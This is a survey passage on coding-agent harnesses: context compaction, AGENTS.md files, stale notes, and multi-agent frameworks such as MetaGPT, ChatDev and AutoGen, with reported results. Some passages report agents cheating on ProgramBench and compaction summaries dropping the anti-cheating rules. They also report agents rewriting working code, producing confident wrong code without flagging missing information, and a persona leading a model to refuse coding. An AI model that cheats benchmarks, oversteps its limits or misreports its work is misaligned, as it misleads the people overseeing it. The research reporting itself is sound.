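Later models score nearly as well with compaction as without it. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 solved 73.87% of SWE-bench Verified with its full context and 73.27% when the harness compacted at 32,000 tokens. Timing may also matter. In *AutoCompact* (2026), compacting at a fixed length slightly lowered the pass rate, while a model trained to choose when to compact did better than with its full history.

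*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the JetBrains study. The researchers built five compaction methods into one harness, OpenCode, and ran them on much longer tasks, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program on ProgramBench. None of the methods clearly beat the default, in which the model summarises its own work. Compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on the research papers when compaction happened at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 when it happened at 260,000 or more. Each benchmark contributed only a few tasks, so small effects would not have shown.

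The summaries also lost some of the agent's rules, which the scores hardly reflect. ProgramBench gives the agent three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three and the tenth left out about two, although the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Once a summary omits a rule, no later summary can restore it. The losses varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.73. This doesn't show that compaction causes cheating, since the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

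Salle and colleagues also listed 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can reread finished code on disk, but an instruction such as "don't touch the database files" may exist only in the conversation.

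### Restarting and retrieval

If the important results are on disk, the harness can drop the conversation. The agent writes down what it has done and what remains, and a new session starts with the original task, the repository and these notes. The user's rules survive if they are part of the task text. Whatever the agent didn't write down is lost, often including the approaches that failed, so the agent may try them again in the new session. In experiments on teams of agents, fresh sessions didn't always do better than resumed ones.

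Retrieval keeps everything in a store and brings back only what a search finds. The idea of moving text between context and storage goes back to *MemGPT* (2023), which adapted it from operating systems. A computer with too little working memory moves blocks of data to disk and fetches them when a program needs them. MemGPT treats the context window as working memory and lets the model move text in and out through function calls. The paper tests this on long documents and on conversations that continue over many sessions. MetaGPT, a framework for teams of agents, uses a shared pool of messages in a related way.

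Retrieval requires the agent to know there is something to look for. One method in the study by Salle and colleagues saved the full conversation to a file before each compaction and told the agent where the file was. Nothing was lost, yet the two newer models did no better on the research papers, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

### Do project instruction files help?

The most common form of memory across sessions is a text file in the repository, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that the harness loads at the start of every session. It typically describes how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public repositories have one.

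Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They ran four models, each in its maker's coding product, on SWE-bench Lite and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such files. They tested each agent with no file, with a model-generated file and, on the new tasks, with the developers' own file.

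Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points and costs by up to 19%. None of these changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Agents followed the files, using the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the repository didn't help them find the right code sooner.

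The evidence on whether context files save tokens and time is mixed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* found that agents with an AGENTS.md file wrote 20% fewer output tokens and that the median task took 70 seconds instead of 99. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no detectable effect on success in 288 runs, whether the harness loaded the file every time or left the agent to look things up. But the experiment had only 17 tasks, so it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. Its most useful result comes from a project whose file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per task without the file and 2.44 times with it.

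A warning like that is worth writing down because an agent can't learn it by reading the code. A folder overview mostly repeats what a search would show. All these studies measure success with tests, which rarely check whether new code follows the team's conventions, so their results may understate the value of files written to make agents follow those conventions.

### A note that is no longer true

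Suppose an agent working on the date library correctly notes that `day_of_year` counts 1 January as day 0. Two days later a programmer changes the function to start at 1, and nobody updates the note. The next week, another agent loads the note and has to write a function that gives the week number.

Without the note, the agent would probably open `day_of_year` and see how it counts. With the note, it seems to have the answer already, and its new function may be off by a day. Stale memory hides a gap that the agent could otherwise notice and fill. The comparison with an operating system fails here because, as Mohammadi and colleagues observe, a computer can mark a stored page as out of date, but nothing marks a sentence in a file when the code it describes changes.

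In a test of coding conventions, a wrong written standard did more harm than no standard. The existing code followed good practice, such as storing money in whole cents. Agents followed that practice in new code in 100% of decisions when a written standard agreed with it, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard called for a worse practice.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found much the same in 40 small projects whose instruction files contradicted the code. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of choices. Claude Code mentioned the contradiction in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output,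 which models learn to rank lower. Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence over documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. However, the file was the outdated side in every project. When a team is halfway through replacing an old convention, the code may be outdated instead, and the same sentence would make agents copy the outdated code.

Stale notes do less damage when something in the environment contradicts them. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested agents with three real instruction files that named paths which had since moved. In 732 runs, agents fixed the bug almost every time, whether the line naming the path was stale, corrected or absent. One file gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed 7.8 tool calls with either the stale command or no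 command, and 5.8 with the correct one. The stale command's failure could be hard to notice, because in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with it, the first check after the fix ran no tests but the shell still reported success. No agent corrected the file in any run.

Missing memory also does harm. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed facts that the agent had no other way to find, the agent failed exactly the four tests that depended on each missing fact. In all eight trials, Claude Opus reported that something was missing. GPT-5 in Codex never did, and produced confident but wrong code each time.

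Dating a note helps only if the date is right. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen models a current calendar entry and an old note naming a different meeting room. The 8-billion-parameter model never used the old note when it was plain, but always used it when it carried a newer date and other signs of being current. An agent could accidentally make an old claim look current in the same way by copying it into a new summary, so the useful date is the day someone last checked the claim against the code.

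Stale notes are common. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a check of 356 repositories, which found that 23.0% had instruction files that referred to outdated code. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of one large project, describes a partial remedy. A program records which specification covers which source files, and at the start of each session it warns the agent if the code has changed but the specification hasn't. Someone still has to read both and correct the one that is wrong.

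## Roles and written handoffs: MetaGPT and ChatDev

Agents can use written notes to pass work to other agents as well as to their own later sessions. In 2023, two research groups built MetaGPT and ChatDev, systems that imitate a software company with a team of agents, each handing its results to the next. Separate prompts assign the model roles such as product manager, chief executive, programmer and tester. Whether such a team does better than a single agent depends on what each role includes besides a job title.

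### What makes up a role

A role can give an agent its own instructions, tools, information and authority. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with two roles that differ in all four. A coder writes functions for finite element analysis, a method for simulating physical structures, and a tester decides when the functions are good enough.

| Part of the role | Coder | Tester |
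|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Develop the requested function | Evaluate each version of it |
| Tools | A Python sandbox, with at most three runs before it must publish a version | A growing set of tests, which the harness reruns on every version |
| Information | Written feedback and the names of failing tests | A compiled version of the function that it can call |
| Authority | Publishes versions for review | Approves the final submission |

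The coder can't tailor its code to test files it has never seen, and it can't change the function after the tester approves it. Neither restriction depends on the persona wording in the prompts, such as "you are a meticulous tester with twenty years of experience", which is the easiest part of a role to write.

### Persona wording on its own

Personas do little to improve accuracy on factual questions. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested models from four families on 2,410 questions, with and without one of 162 roles in the prompt. Adding a role did not improve accuracy overall, and the effect of any particular role was largely unpredictable. In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that expert personas did not reliably help on difficult academic questions, while layperson and toddler personas often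 lowered accuracy. They recommend focusing on task-specific instructions instead.

The results for code are more mixed. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas improved format and tone but lowered coding scores by 0.65 points on a ten-point scale. But models trained on long chains of reasoning did better at coding with any persona, relevant or not, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the longer prompt. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), all 18 demographic personas raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on 1,055 programming problems, from 36.7% to an average of 41.2%. Since every persona helped, the identity itself is again an unlikely cause of the gain. A Gemini model's score fell by an average of 1.5 points.

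Some evidence favours personas. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert personas often helped or made no difference, though irrelevant persona details, such as a name or a colour, frequently made results worse. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024), persona prompts lowered the pass rate but made the code easier to maintain.

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested fuller characters, each with a life story several paragraphs long. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 wrote code with no persona, as a minimalist senior engineer, as a thorough senior engineer, or as a research librarian. The minimalist persona made Opus's answers 30% shorter, and the thorough one made them 16% longer. Neither improved correctness, but there was little room for improvement because Opus already passed 92% of test cases without a persona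 and GPT-5.5 passed 97%.

The librarian persona lowered Opus's score from 92% to 67%. Of Opus's 60 answers, 55 mentioned being a librarian and 12 contained no code, although the persona included no instruction to avoid coding. GPT-5.5 wrote the code without adopting the persona. A persona can therefore stop a model from using its abilities, but the evidence that it can add abilities is weak.

### How MetaGPT works

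*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) simulates a company with five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality assurance (QA) engineer. Each has a name, a profile, a goal and constraints, and some have special tools. The product manager can search the web, and the engineer can run code.

The roles follow a standard operating procedure, which in a company is a written routine for who does what, in which order, and what each person must deliver. Programmers fixed the order of MetaGPT's roles in advance, so the system as a whole is closer to a workflow than to an agent, although Hong and colleagues call each role an agent.

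The roles communicate through documents with required formats. Hong and colleagues wanted to keep messages from being distorted as they pass between roles, as happens in the game of Chinese whispers. Each role publishes its documents to a shared message pool and subscribes to the kinds it needs. The architect, for example, subscribes to the product manager's requirements and can ignore the QA engineer's documents. Each role needs only one connection to the pool, whereas giving every pair of *n* roles its own channel would take n(n − 1)/2 channels, or ten for five roles.

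The pool also determines when each role works. Let P be the set of documents in the pool and Iᵣ the set that role *r* needs. The role starts when

Iᵣ ⊆ P

which means that all its inputs exist. This rule doesn't check whether the inputs are correct. The architect cannot start without a requirements document, but it can start with a wrong one.

Suppose a user asks for a command-line program that prints the weekday of any date.

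1. *Requirements.* The product manager publishes a requirements document with goals, user stories, an analysis of competing products and a list of requirements. One story might be "As a user, I want to type a date and see its weekday", and one requirement might be an error message for 30 February.
2. *Design.* The requirements document now exists, so the architect starts. It publishes a list of files, say `main.py` and `dates.py`, along with the data structures and the interfaces between files. One interface is `weekday(year: int, month: int, day: int) -> str`. A diagram shows `main.py` reading the date, calling `weekday` and printing the answer.
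3. *Tasks.* The project manager turns the design into a task list, with one task for each file.
4. *Code.* The engineer writes `dates.py` and a few tests for it, then runs them. If `weekday(2024, 2, 29)` returns Friday instead of Thursday, the engineer compares the error with the requirements, the design and its earlier attempts, then repairs the code and runs the tests again. The loop ends when the tests pass or after three retries.
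5. *Tests.* The QA engineer writes further unit tests for the finished code, perhaps including one for 30 February, and looks for remaining bugs.

The interface in step 2 does the most to make the files work together. The engineer can write `main.py` without seeing `dates.py`, because the design gives the function's name, its inputs and the type of its result. But the repair loop changes only the code, and the procedure has no step for sending the design back to the architect. If the architect forgets to say how `weekday` should report an impossible date, the engineer has to guess.

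The demonstration in the MetaGPT paper's appendix shows how documents can contain errors. The user asks for an app for drawing images, but the requirements document describes a tool that reads colours off the screen. The code is for a colour-selection button, which would suit a drawing app. Hong and colleagues may have combined documents from two runs. In the QA engineer's test file, the line that imports the class to be tested is also only a comment, so the tests would crash before checking anything.

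### MetaGPT's results in 2023

With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval and 87.7% of MBPP on the first attempt, both record scores. Hong and colleagues compared the HumanEval score with 67% for GPT-4 alone, a figure from OpenAI's technical report. Their appendix reports higher HumanEval scores from their own runs of GPT-4, which averaged 72.4% with the plain problem as its prompt and 81.2% when a script extracted the code from its reply.

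The run-test-repair loop added 4.2 points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP. Without the loop, MetaGPT therefore scored about 81.7% on HumanEval, almost the same as a single call to GPT-4 followed by the extraction script. The comparison is rough, since the runs may have used different versions of GPT-4, but it suggests that running the code produced nearly all of MetaGPT's gain over the single call. That makes sense for HumanEval, where each task is a single function with little design to hand over.

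Documents should matter more in SoftwareDev, a set of 70 requests for small programs such as a Snake game or a customer database. People scored how well each program ran, from 1 (failure) to 4 (flawless). On seven of the 70 tasks, MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. MetaGPT's programs needed an average of 0.83 manual corrections, against 2.5 for ChatDev's. MetaGPT used more tokens, 31,255 against 19,292, but wrote about three times as much code. Hong and colleagues treat using fewer tokens per line as higher productivity, though a longer program isn't necessarily better.

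MetaGPT without the repair loop scored 3.67 in this comparison and 3.36 across all 70 tasks, so the seven chosen tasks may have been slightly easier than the rest. The 70 programs cost an average of $1.12 each.

Hong and colleagues also removed roles one at a time, though on only two tasks.

| Roles in the team | Cost | Manual corrections | Score for running (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $0.92 | 10 | 1.0 |
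| Engineer, product manager | $1.06 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | $1.20 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | $1.25 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | $1.39 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The complete team clearly performed best and cost about 50% more than the engineer alone. But MetaGPT's engineer is supposed to work from requirements and a design, so running it without them is a poor test of how well an agent built to work alone would do. A fairer test would have one agent write the same documents and then the code. This experiment can't show whether the benefit came from dividing the work or from planning it in writing.

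The choice of model also made a large difference. On five SoftwareDev tasks, MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model.

Tasks this small can show that a team produces a few files that run together, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work on an existing codebase, where an agent has to learn how the code behaves before designing a change. MetaGPT's average program in the seven-task comparison had 251 lines, while the libraries in NL2Repo-Pro have a median of 74,000 lines. At that size, a design is likely to need changes during the work, and MetaGPT's one-way procedure makes such changes hard. The scores also depended on people judging how the programs ran, so a program could look finished and still give wrong answers for unusual inputs.

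### ChatDev's chain of chats

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides software development into design, coding and testing, and splits these phases into five subtasks. It assigns two roles to each subtask, from a set that includes a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. One agent gives instructions and the other proposes solutions. They talk until they agree, until two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or until they have had ten rounds. AutoGen, a more general framework, is also based on conversation.

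The assistant can ask questions before it answers, a technique that Qian and colleagues call communicative dehallucination. In the weekday program, the reviewer might tell the programmer to handle impossible dates. The programmer could ask whether the program should print a message or stop with an error code before editing the code. MetaGPT's engineer would have to look for the answer in the documents.

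Asking questions takes extra turns. Qian and colleagues also report that models in a plain exchange swapped roles, repeated instructions and gave fake replies, so ChatDev's prompts specify how each role should communicate and when to stop.

ChatDev relies on written handoffs too, because only the agreed solution goes on to the next phase. This keeps the prompts short, but the next pair doesn't see which alternatives the previous pair rejected or why. If the designers ruled out a graphical interface for a good reason and recorded only what they chose instead, a later programmer may propose one again.

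A required format can ensure that a document has a section on interfaces, but the section may still be too vague to use. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) found that MetaGPT's plans were often too abstract for its coder to interpret correctly. Adding a step to interpret the plan helped MetaGPT much more than rewording the original request in several ways. In PairCoder, a system that writes clearer plans, the rewording helped more.

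Qian and colleagues compared ChatDev with MetaGPT and GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system, on 1,200 software requests, using GPT-3.5 for every system. About 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's and 36% of GPT-Engineer's. Human judges preferred ChatDev's program to MetaGPT's in 88% of pairs. The MetaGPT paper reported the opposite ranking, with ChatDev far behind.

Each system outperformed the other in its own developers' test, but the two tests used different models, tasks and scoring. GPT-3.5 may also have been unable to produce MetaGPT's formats reliably. Neither result settles whether documents or dialogue work better. ChatDev's automatic measures checked whether a program ran, whether it contained unfinished placeholders and how closely its code resembled the request in meaning, but not whether it gave correct results.

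Qian and colleagues also stopped the chain early to see what each phase contributed. After the programmer had filled in missing code, 74% of programs ran, rising to 81% after review and 88% after testing. The full chain reached 84% when the assistant asked no questions.

Removing the role descriptions did far more damage, cutting the share from 88% to 58%. But ChatDev's descriptions contained directions for the work as well as job titles. One direction was to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote command-line programs. Another was to look carefully for bugs, and without it the reviewer's feedback became too general to act on. The experiment removed these directions along with the titles, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the titles themselves and does not necessarily contradict the persona studies.

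### Role teams against single agents

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues formally that one agent can do the work of a whole team if every role runs on the same model and sees the same text. A single conversation switches to each role's prompt in turn and keeps the same visible history, tools and settings. At every step the model receives exactly what a separate agent in that role would have received, so the two arrangements are equally likely to produce any given transcript.

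The single conversation can also cost less. If Lₜ is the length of the input at step *t*, ΔLₜ the part of it that is new, and gₜ the length of the output, then

cost of separate agents ∝ Σ (Lₜ + gₜ)

cost of one conversation ∝ Σ (ΔLₜ + gₜ)

In the single conversation, the model processes only the new text at each step and reuses stored results for the earlier text. With ordinary prompt caching, this works only if the new role's instructions come after the shared history.

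The argument does not cover roles that use different models or have different information. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the tester hides its test files from the coder, which would be able to see them in a single shared history. Separation may also help an agent stay focused on its task. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) uses a team of agents to translate whole repositories from one programming language to another. Without an independent validator, the translator had to check its own work in the same context, and it took more actions and looped more.

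On small problems, the extra roles mostly add running time. *Single-Agent versus Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Automated Programming* (Yu, Alégroth and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with a team of four on 133 LeetCode problems, short programming exercises like those in job interviews. The team had an analyser, a designer, an agent to execute the code and a verifier. Over three replications, the single agent's solutions passed 98.50% of the time and the team's 97.74%, a difference of one problem in 133. The team took four times as long, but its code was slightly simpler, with 3.6% fewer lines and 4.8% lower cyclomatic complexity, a measure of the number of separate paths through a program.

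The single agent failed only two problems on average, so the team could have solved at most two more on average. The experiment is good evidence against using four roles for LeetCode problems, but it provides little evidence about harder work.

Adding roles doesn't always make code simpler. Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared ways of combining an analyst, coder, tester and debugger on HumanEval. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, the six combinations fell into two groups. One group's code was 50% to 130% more complex than the other's but didn't pass more tests.

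*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) is a better test of roles on real repositories. Its team has a manager, a researcher, an engineer and a reviewer, each with its own workspace. The researcher investigates the issue and writes a specification, and the engineer submits a patch on GitHub. The reviewer can comment on individual lines, request changes or approve the patch, and the task is complete only after approval. Agyn's manager chooses which role works next and how many rounds of review to hold, whereas MetaGPT follows a fixed procedure. All communication goes through the manager, which at first sometimes stalled waiting for agents that had already finished. Benkovich and Valkov fixed this by requiring each agent to signal when it was done.

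Agyn solved 72.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Agyn, with GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex | 72.2% |
| OpenHands, with GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent, with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort | 71.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent, with GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort | 65.0% |

Agyn's 7.2-point lead over mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 suggests that teams help, but its lead over OpenHands, another single-agent system, is only two tasks out of 500. Benkovich and Valkov advise caution about small differences. Agyn's engineer and reviewer also used GPT-5-Codex, a model specialised for code, and the comparison includes no single-agent result for that model. The researchers did not remove any role to measure its contribution.

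Two details of the runs may have helped Agyn. When an environment failure interrupted a task, the researchers let the agents continue from their saved work. They also told the agents to give low priority to automated checks unrelated to the requested change, after seeing such checks repeatedly derail runs. Both choices are sensible in everyday development, but they make comparisons with other benchmark scores less exact. The second is also somewhat at odds with the claim that the researchers did not tune the system for the benchmark.

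Agyn shows that a team with independent review can match good single agents on real bug reports, but it doesn't show that the roles made the team better. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0% using mini-SWE-agent, which has one loop and no roles, though some unknown part of that score may be due to contamination.

### MetaGPT and ChatDev in 2026

Both projects still exist, but their makers have moved on from the original research systems. The ChatDev project page dates the release of version 2.0 to 7 January 2026, and the original virtual company is now in a separate maintenance branch. OpenBMB, the group behind ChatDev, describes the new version in *ChatDev 2.0 Release* as a general platform on which users can assemble teams of agents for many kinds of task without writing code.

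MetaGPT became a commercial product called MGX in 2024 and now continues as Atoms, which its makers promote as a way to build and run a business. The product still presents its agents as company staff. Product Hunt's *MGX (now Atoms)* page lists a team leader, a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a data analyst that users can chat with.

The survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) classifies MetaGPT and ChatDev as early systems with predefined stages and specialist roles. It contrasts them with Codex and Claude Code, leading coding products where several agents can work in parallel on the same project.

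## Coordination by conversation: AutoGen

AutoGen (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), an open-source framework from Microsoft Research and its university partners, lets the order of work emerge from a conversation, whereas MetaGPT and ChatDev set it in advance. It represents every participant as an object that sends and receives messages, whether its replies come from a language model, a program or a person. The programmer defines the participants and their rules for replying, and the messages they exchange determine which step comes next.

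### Participants and automatic replies

The basic class is `ConversableAgent`, which can use a model, tools, a person or any mixture of these. Most applications start from two ready-made versions. An `AssistantAgent` uses a model to write answers and code. A `UserProxyAgent` stands in for the user and can ask a person for input, run code that it finds in a message, or call a function that the model has requested. AutoGen uses the word "agent" broadly enough to include a proxy that only runs code, which contains no model and makes no decisions.

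When a participant receives a message, it calls its `generate_reply` function and sends the result back to the sender, unless a stopping condition is met. Programmers can add their own reply functions, such as one that consults another participant before answering. Two participants need no central controller, because each reply triggers the next.

The proxy's `human_input_mode` setting determines when a person takes part. With `ALWAYS`, the proxy requests input at each of its turns. If the person skips the turn instead of typing a comment, the proxy runs any code in the message as usual. With `NEVER`, it doesn't request input. Wu and colleagues advise developers to start with `ALWAYS`, which exposes unusual cases and weak prompts, and to switch to `NEVER` once the system works on a small scale.

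### A coding exchange, message by message

Suppose a shop owner keeps sales in a file named `sales.csv` and wants to know which month had the highest total. The settings below are adapted from *Task Solving with Code Generation, Execution and Debugging*, an example from AG2, a project that later split off from AutoGen.

```python
def finished(message):
    text = message.get("content", "")
    return text.rstrip().endswith("TERMINATE")

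proxy = UserProxyAgent(
    name="proxy",
    human_input_mode="NEVER",
    is_termination_msg=finished,
    max_consecutive_auto_reply=10,
    code_execution_config={"executor": executor},
)
```

A run could consist of six messages.

1. *Task.* The proxy sends the owner's question to the assistant.
2. *First code.* The assistant's `generate_reply` calls the model, which writes a script that converts each amount with `float(row["amount"])` and adds up the months.
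3. *Failed run.* The proxy finds a block of code and runs it. It replies with exit code 1 and the error `could not convert string to float: '1,250.00'`.
4. *Repair.* The assistant's standing instructions are to correct errors and send the code again. The model sees the comma in the amount and sends a new script that removes commas first.
5. *Successful run.* The proxy replies with exit code 0 and the output, `2026-03 48210.5`.
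6. *Stop.* The assistant answers that March had the highest sales and ends with the word `TERMINATE`. The function `finished` returns true, so the proxy sends no reply.

The model ran three times, in messages 2, 4 and 6. AutoGen counts two agents here, but the proxy does the job of a harness. If we count loops with separate histories, there is one agent with a tool for running code. This difference matters when judging the paper's experiments.

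### Control in English and in Python

The stopping rule in this exchange combines an English instruction telling the model to write `TERMINATE` when the task is done with a Python function that checks for the word. AutoGen mixes English and Python throughout. English instructions let the model make judgments that are hard to program, such as whether an answer is complete, while Python code sets limits the model can't override, such as the ten replies allowed above. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models don't follow every instruction perfectly, so other parts of a system have to handle the exceptions.

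Small mistakes by the model can make the rule fail. If the model writes `TERMINATE.` with a full stop, `finished` returns false and the proxy keeps replying until it reaches its limit. If the model puts code and `TERMINATE` in the same message, the proxy stops without running the code.

A control phrase can also trigger an action. In one application, the proxy searches a library's documentation and sends the closest passages to the assistant. If they don't contain the answer, the assistant replies `UPDATE CONTEXT`, and the proxy fetches the next ones. Wu and colleagues tested this with a question about FLAML, a Python machine-learning library that had gained new features after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 made up a parameter named `spark` when it answered without the documentation, but used the real one, `use_spark`, when it had the documentation.

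A participant can also pause one conversation to hold another, called a nested chat. In AG2's planning example, a coding assistant can call a function named `ask_planner`. The function opens a side conversation with a second model, which is instructed to suggest steps but no concrete code, and returns its suggestion. The assistant's model decides whether to call the function. To require a consultation every time, a programmer can put the nested chat in a custom reply function instead.

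### Group chat and its pilot study

When a conversation has three or more participants, AutoGen's `GroupChatManager` manages who speaks next. It repeatedly selects a speaker, collects the reply and broadcasts it to the other participants. A model chooses each speaker based on the conversation so far and the participants' roles. For example, the manager can return to the engineer when a program fails, or select a critic to check whether a program that ran successfully does what the user wanted.

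Wu and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks they wrote themselves. One was to calculate the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at their lowest price in the last 30 days and selling them at their highest, then save the result to a file. The group had a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor. They compared it with a pair of agents, an assistant and a user proxy, and with the same group using a different prompt to select speakers. The main version framed the selection as role play, while the alternative put the roles, the history and the next speaker's task into one plain prompt.

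| System | Model | Tasks solved (of 12) | Average model calls | Failures to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | 9.9 | 9 |
| Group, role-play selection | GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Group, task-based selection | GPT-3.5-turbo | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Pair | GPT-4 | 9 | 6.8 | 3 |
| Group, role-play selection | GPT-4 | 11 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Group, task-based selection | GPT-4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

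The group's lead of one or two tasks could easily be chance. The failures to stop are more striking. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the pair solved eight tasks and failed to stop on nine, so on at least five tasks it continued the conversation after finding the answer, which probably explains many of its extra calls. The group with task-based selection solved fewer tasks than the pair, which suggests that adding members helps little if the manager chooses among them badly.

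### The safeguard experiment

The paper's coding application is a new version of OptiGuide, which answers questions about supply chains. A user might ask what would happen if a coffee company stopped shipping from one supplier to one roastery. Three participants handle the question. The Commander receives it and passes it to the Writer, which writes code to add the restriction to a mathematical model of the supply chain. The Commander then sends the code to the Safeguard, which checks that the code is not malicious and does not leak information. If the Safeguard approves, the Commander runs the code and asks the Writer to explain the result. If the Safeguard rejects the code or the code crashes, the Commander returns the problem to the Writer.

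To test the separate Safeguard, Wu and colleagues built a single agent that both wrote the code and judged its safety. They gave each system 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, and measured the F1 score for identifying unsafe code:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, and R is the share of unsafe cases that the system flags. A system that flags everything gets a perfect R but a low P, so it can't score well on F₁. The separate Safeguard raised F₁ by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

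Comparison with a single agent is a reasonable test of whether a model should check its own code, and the result favours separating writing from checking. But the advantage was much smaller with the better model, and the score measures only how well the system detects unsafe code, not the quality of its answers. A fixed program that sends each script to a model with a fresh prompt would separate the two tasks just as well, so the Safeguard doesn't have to be an agent.

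Wu and colleagues also report that OptiGuide saved users about two thirds of their time compared with ChatGPT and its Code Interpreter. The comparison involved one expert programmer and ten questions, and each system answered eight correctly. Code Interpreter could run Python but not Gurobi, the optimisation software the task required, so the programmer had to copy the code and run it by hand. The time saved came from access to Gurobi rather than from the number of agents.

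### How strong were the single-agent baselines?

AutoGen's assistant and proxy solved 69.48% of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. GPT-4 alone was a weak baseline because, unlike the pair, it could not run code. On 120 of the hardest problems, the pair also beat ChatGPT with Code Interpreter, the paper's strongest single-agent baseline. But the pair is itself one model with a code runner, so this result shows that AutoGen was a good harness for its time and does not show that several agents are better than one.

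A test on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, added a third agent to the assistant and executor. The original two succeeded on 54% of tasks, the same as a single ReAct agent running on an older model, and adding the third raised this to 69%. The third agent supplied facts such as "You must find and take the object before you can examine it", once at the start and again whenever the assistant repeated an action three times in a row. An ordinary harness could insert the same reminders, so the gain is better evidence for the reminders than for a third agent.

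None of these experiments compares a team of models with a strong single agent on a large set of coding tasks. The group-chat pilot comes closest, because its pair of agents could write and run code, but it had only 12 tasks. Wu and colleagues left open which tasks benefit from several agents. They observed that CAMEL, a system of role-playing agents that couldn't run code, failed on most of the problems they gave it, and concluded that role play is not enough without tools.

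### Flexible order and its costs

Conversation lets agents choose the next step based on anything that has happened so far. Wu and colleagues gave a mathematics problem to MetaGPT, whose roles always proceed from requirements to design to code. It began developing software to solve the problem and usually did not reach an answer. AutoGen's assistant could write a few lines of Python, read the output and stop. The comparison comes from AutoGen's developers, but the outcome follows directly from MetaGPT's fixed sequence of steps.

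MetaGPT's fixed order should work better than a group chat when a program has several files that must fit together. In the weekday program, MetaGPT's architect specifies the function that connects the two files before the engineer writes either. In a group chat, the manager may pick the engineer first, and the engineer may write both files before anyone decides how to report an impossible date. A critic might notice the problem later, but the manager may not call on the critic, and the engineer may not update both files. No experiment has tested the two frameworks on this case.

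Group chats also become expensive as they grow. The harness resends the history at every step, as it does for a single agent, but here it does so twice per turn, once for the manager's model to select a speaker and once for the speaker's model to reply. If each message adds 1,000 tokens, 30 turns use 930,000 input tokens, twice as many as with a fixed order of speakers. Caching lowers the price, but each speaker's model still has to find the relevant information among messages meant for other agents.

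Ending a run is harder in AutoGen than in a single-agent harness, where a reply without a tool call ends it. In AutoGen, the recipient of a message replies by default, even if the message contains no code. Two participants can therefore go on thanking each other or repeating an answer until they reach a limit. Lowering the limit reduces the tokens wasted after the work is finished, but it also cuts off difficult repairs.

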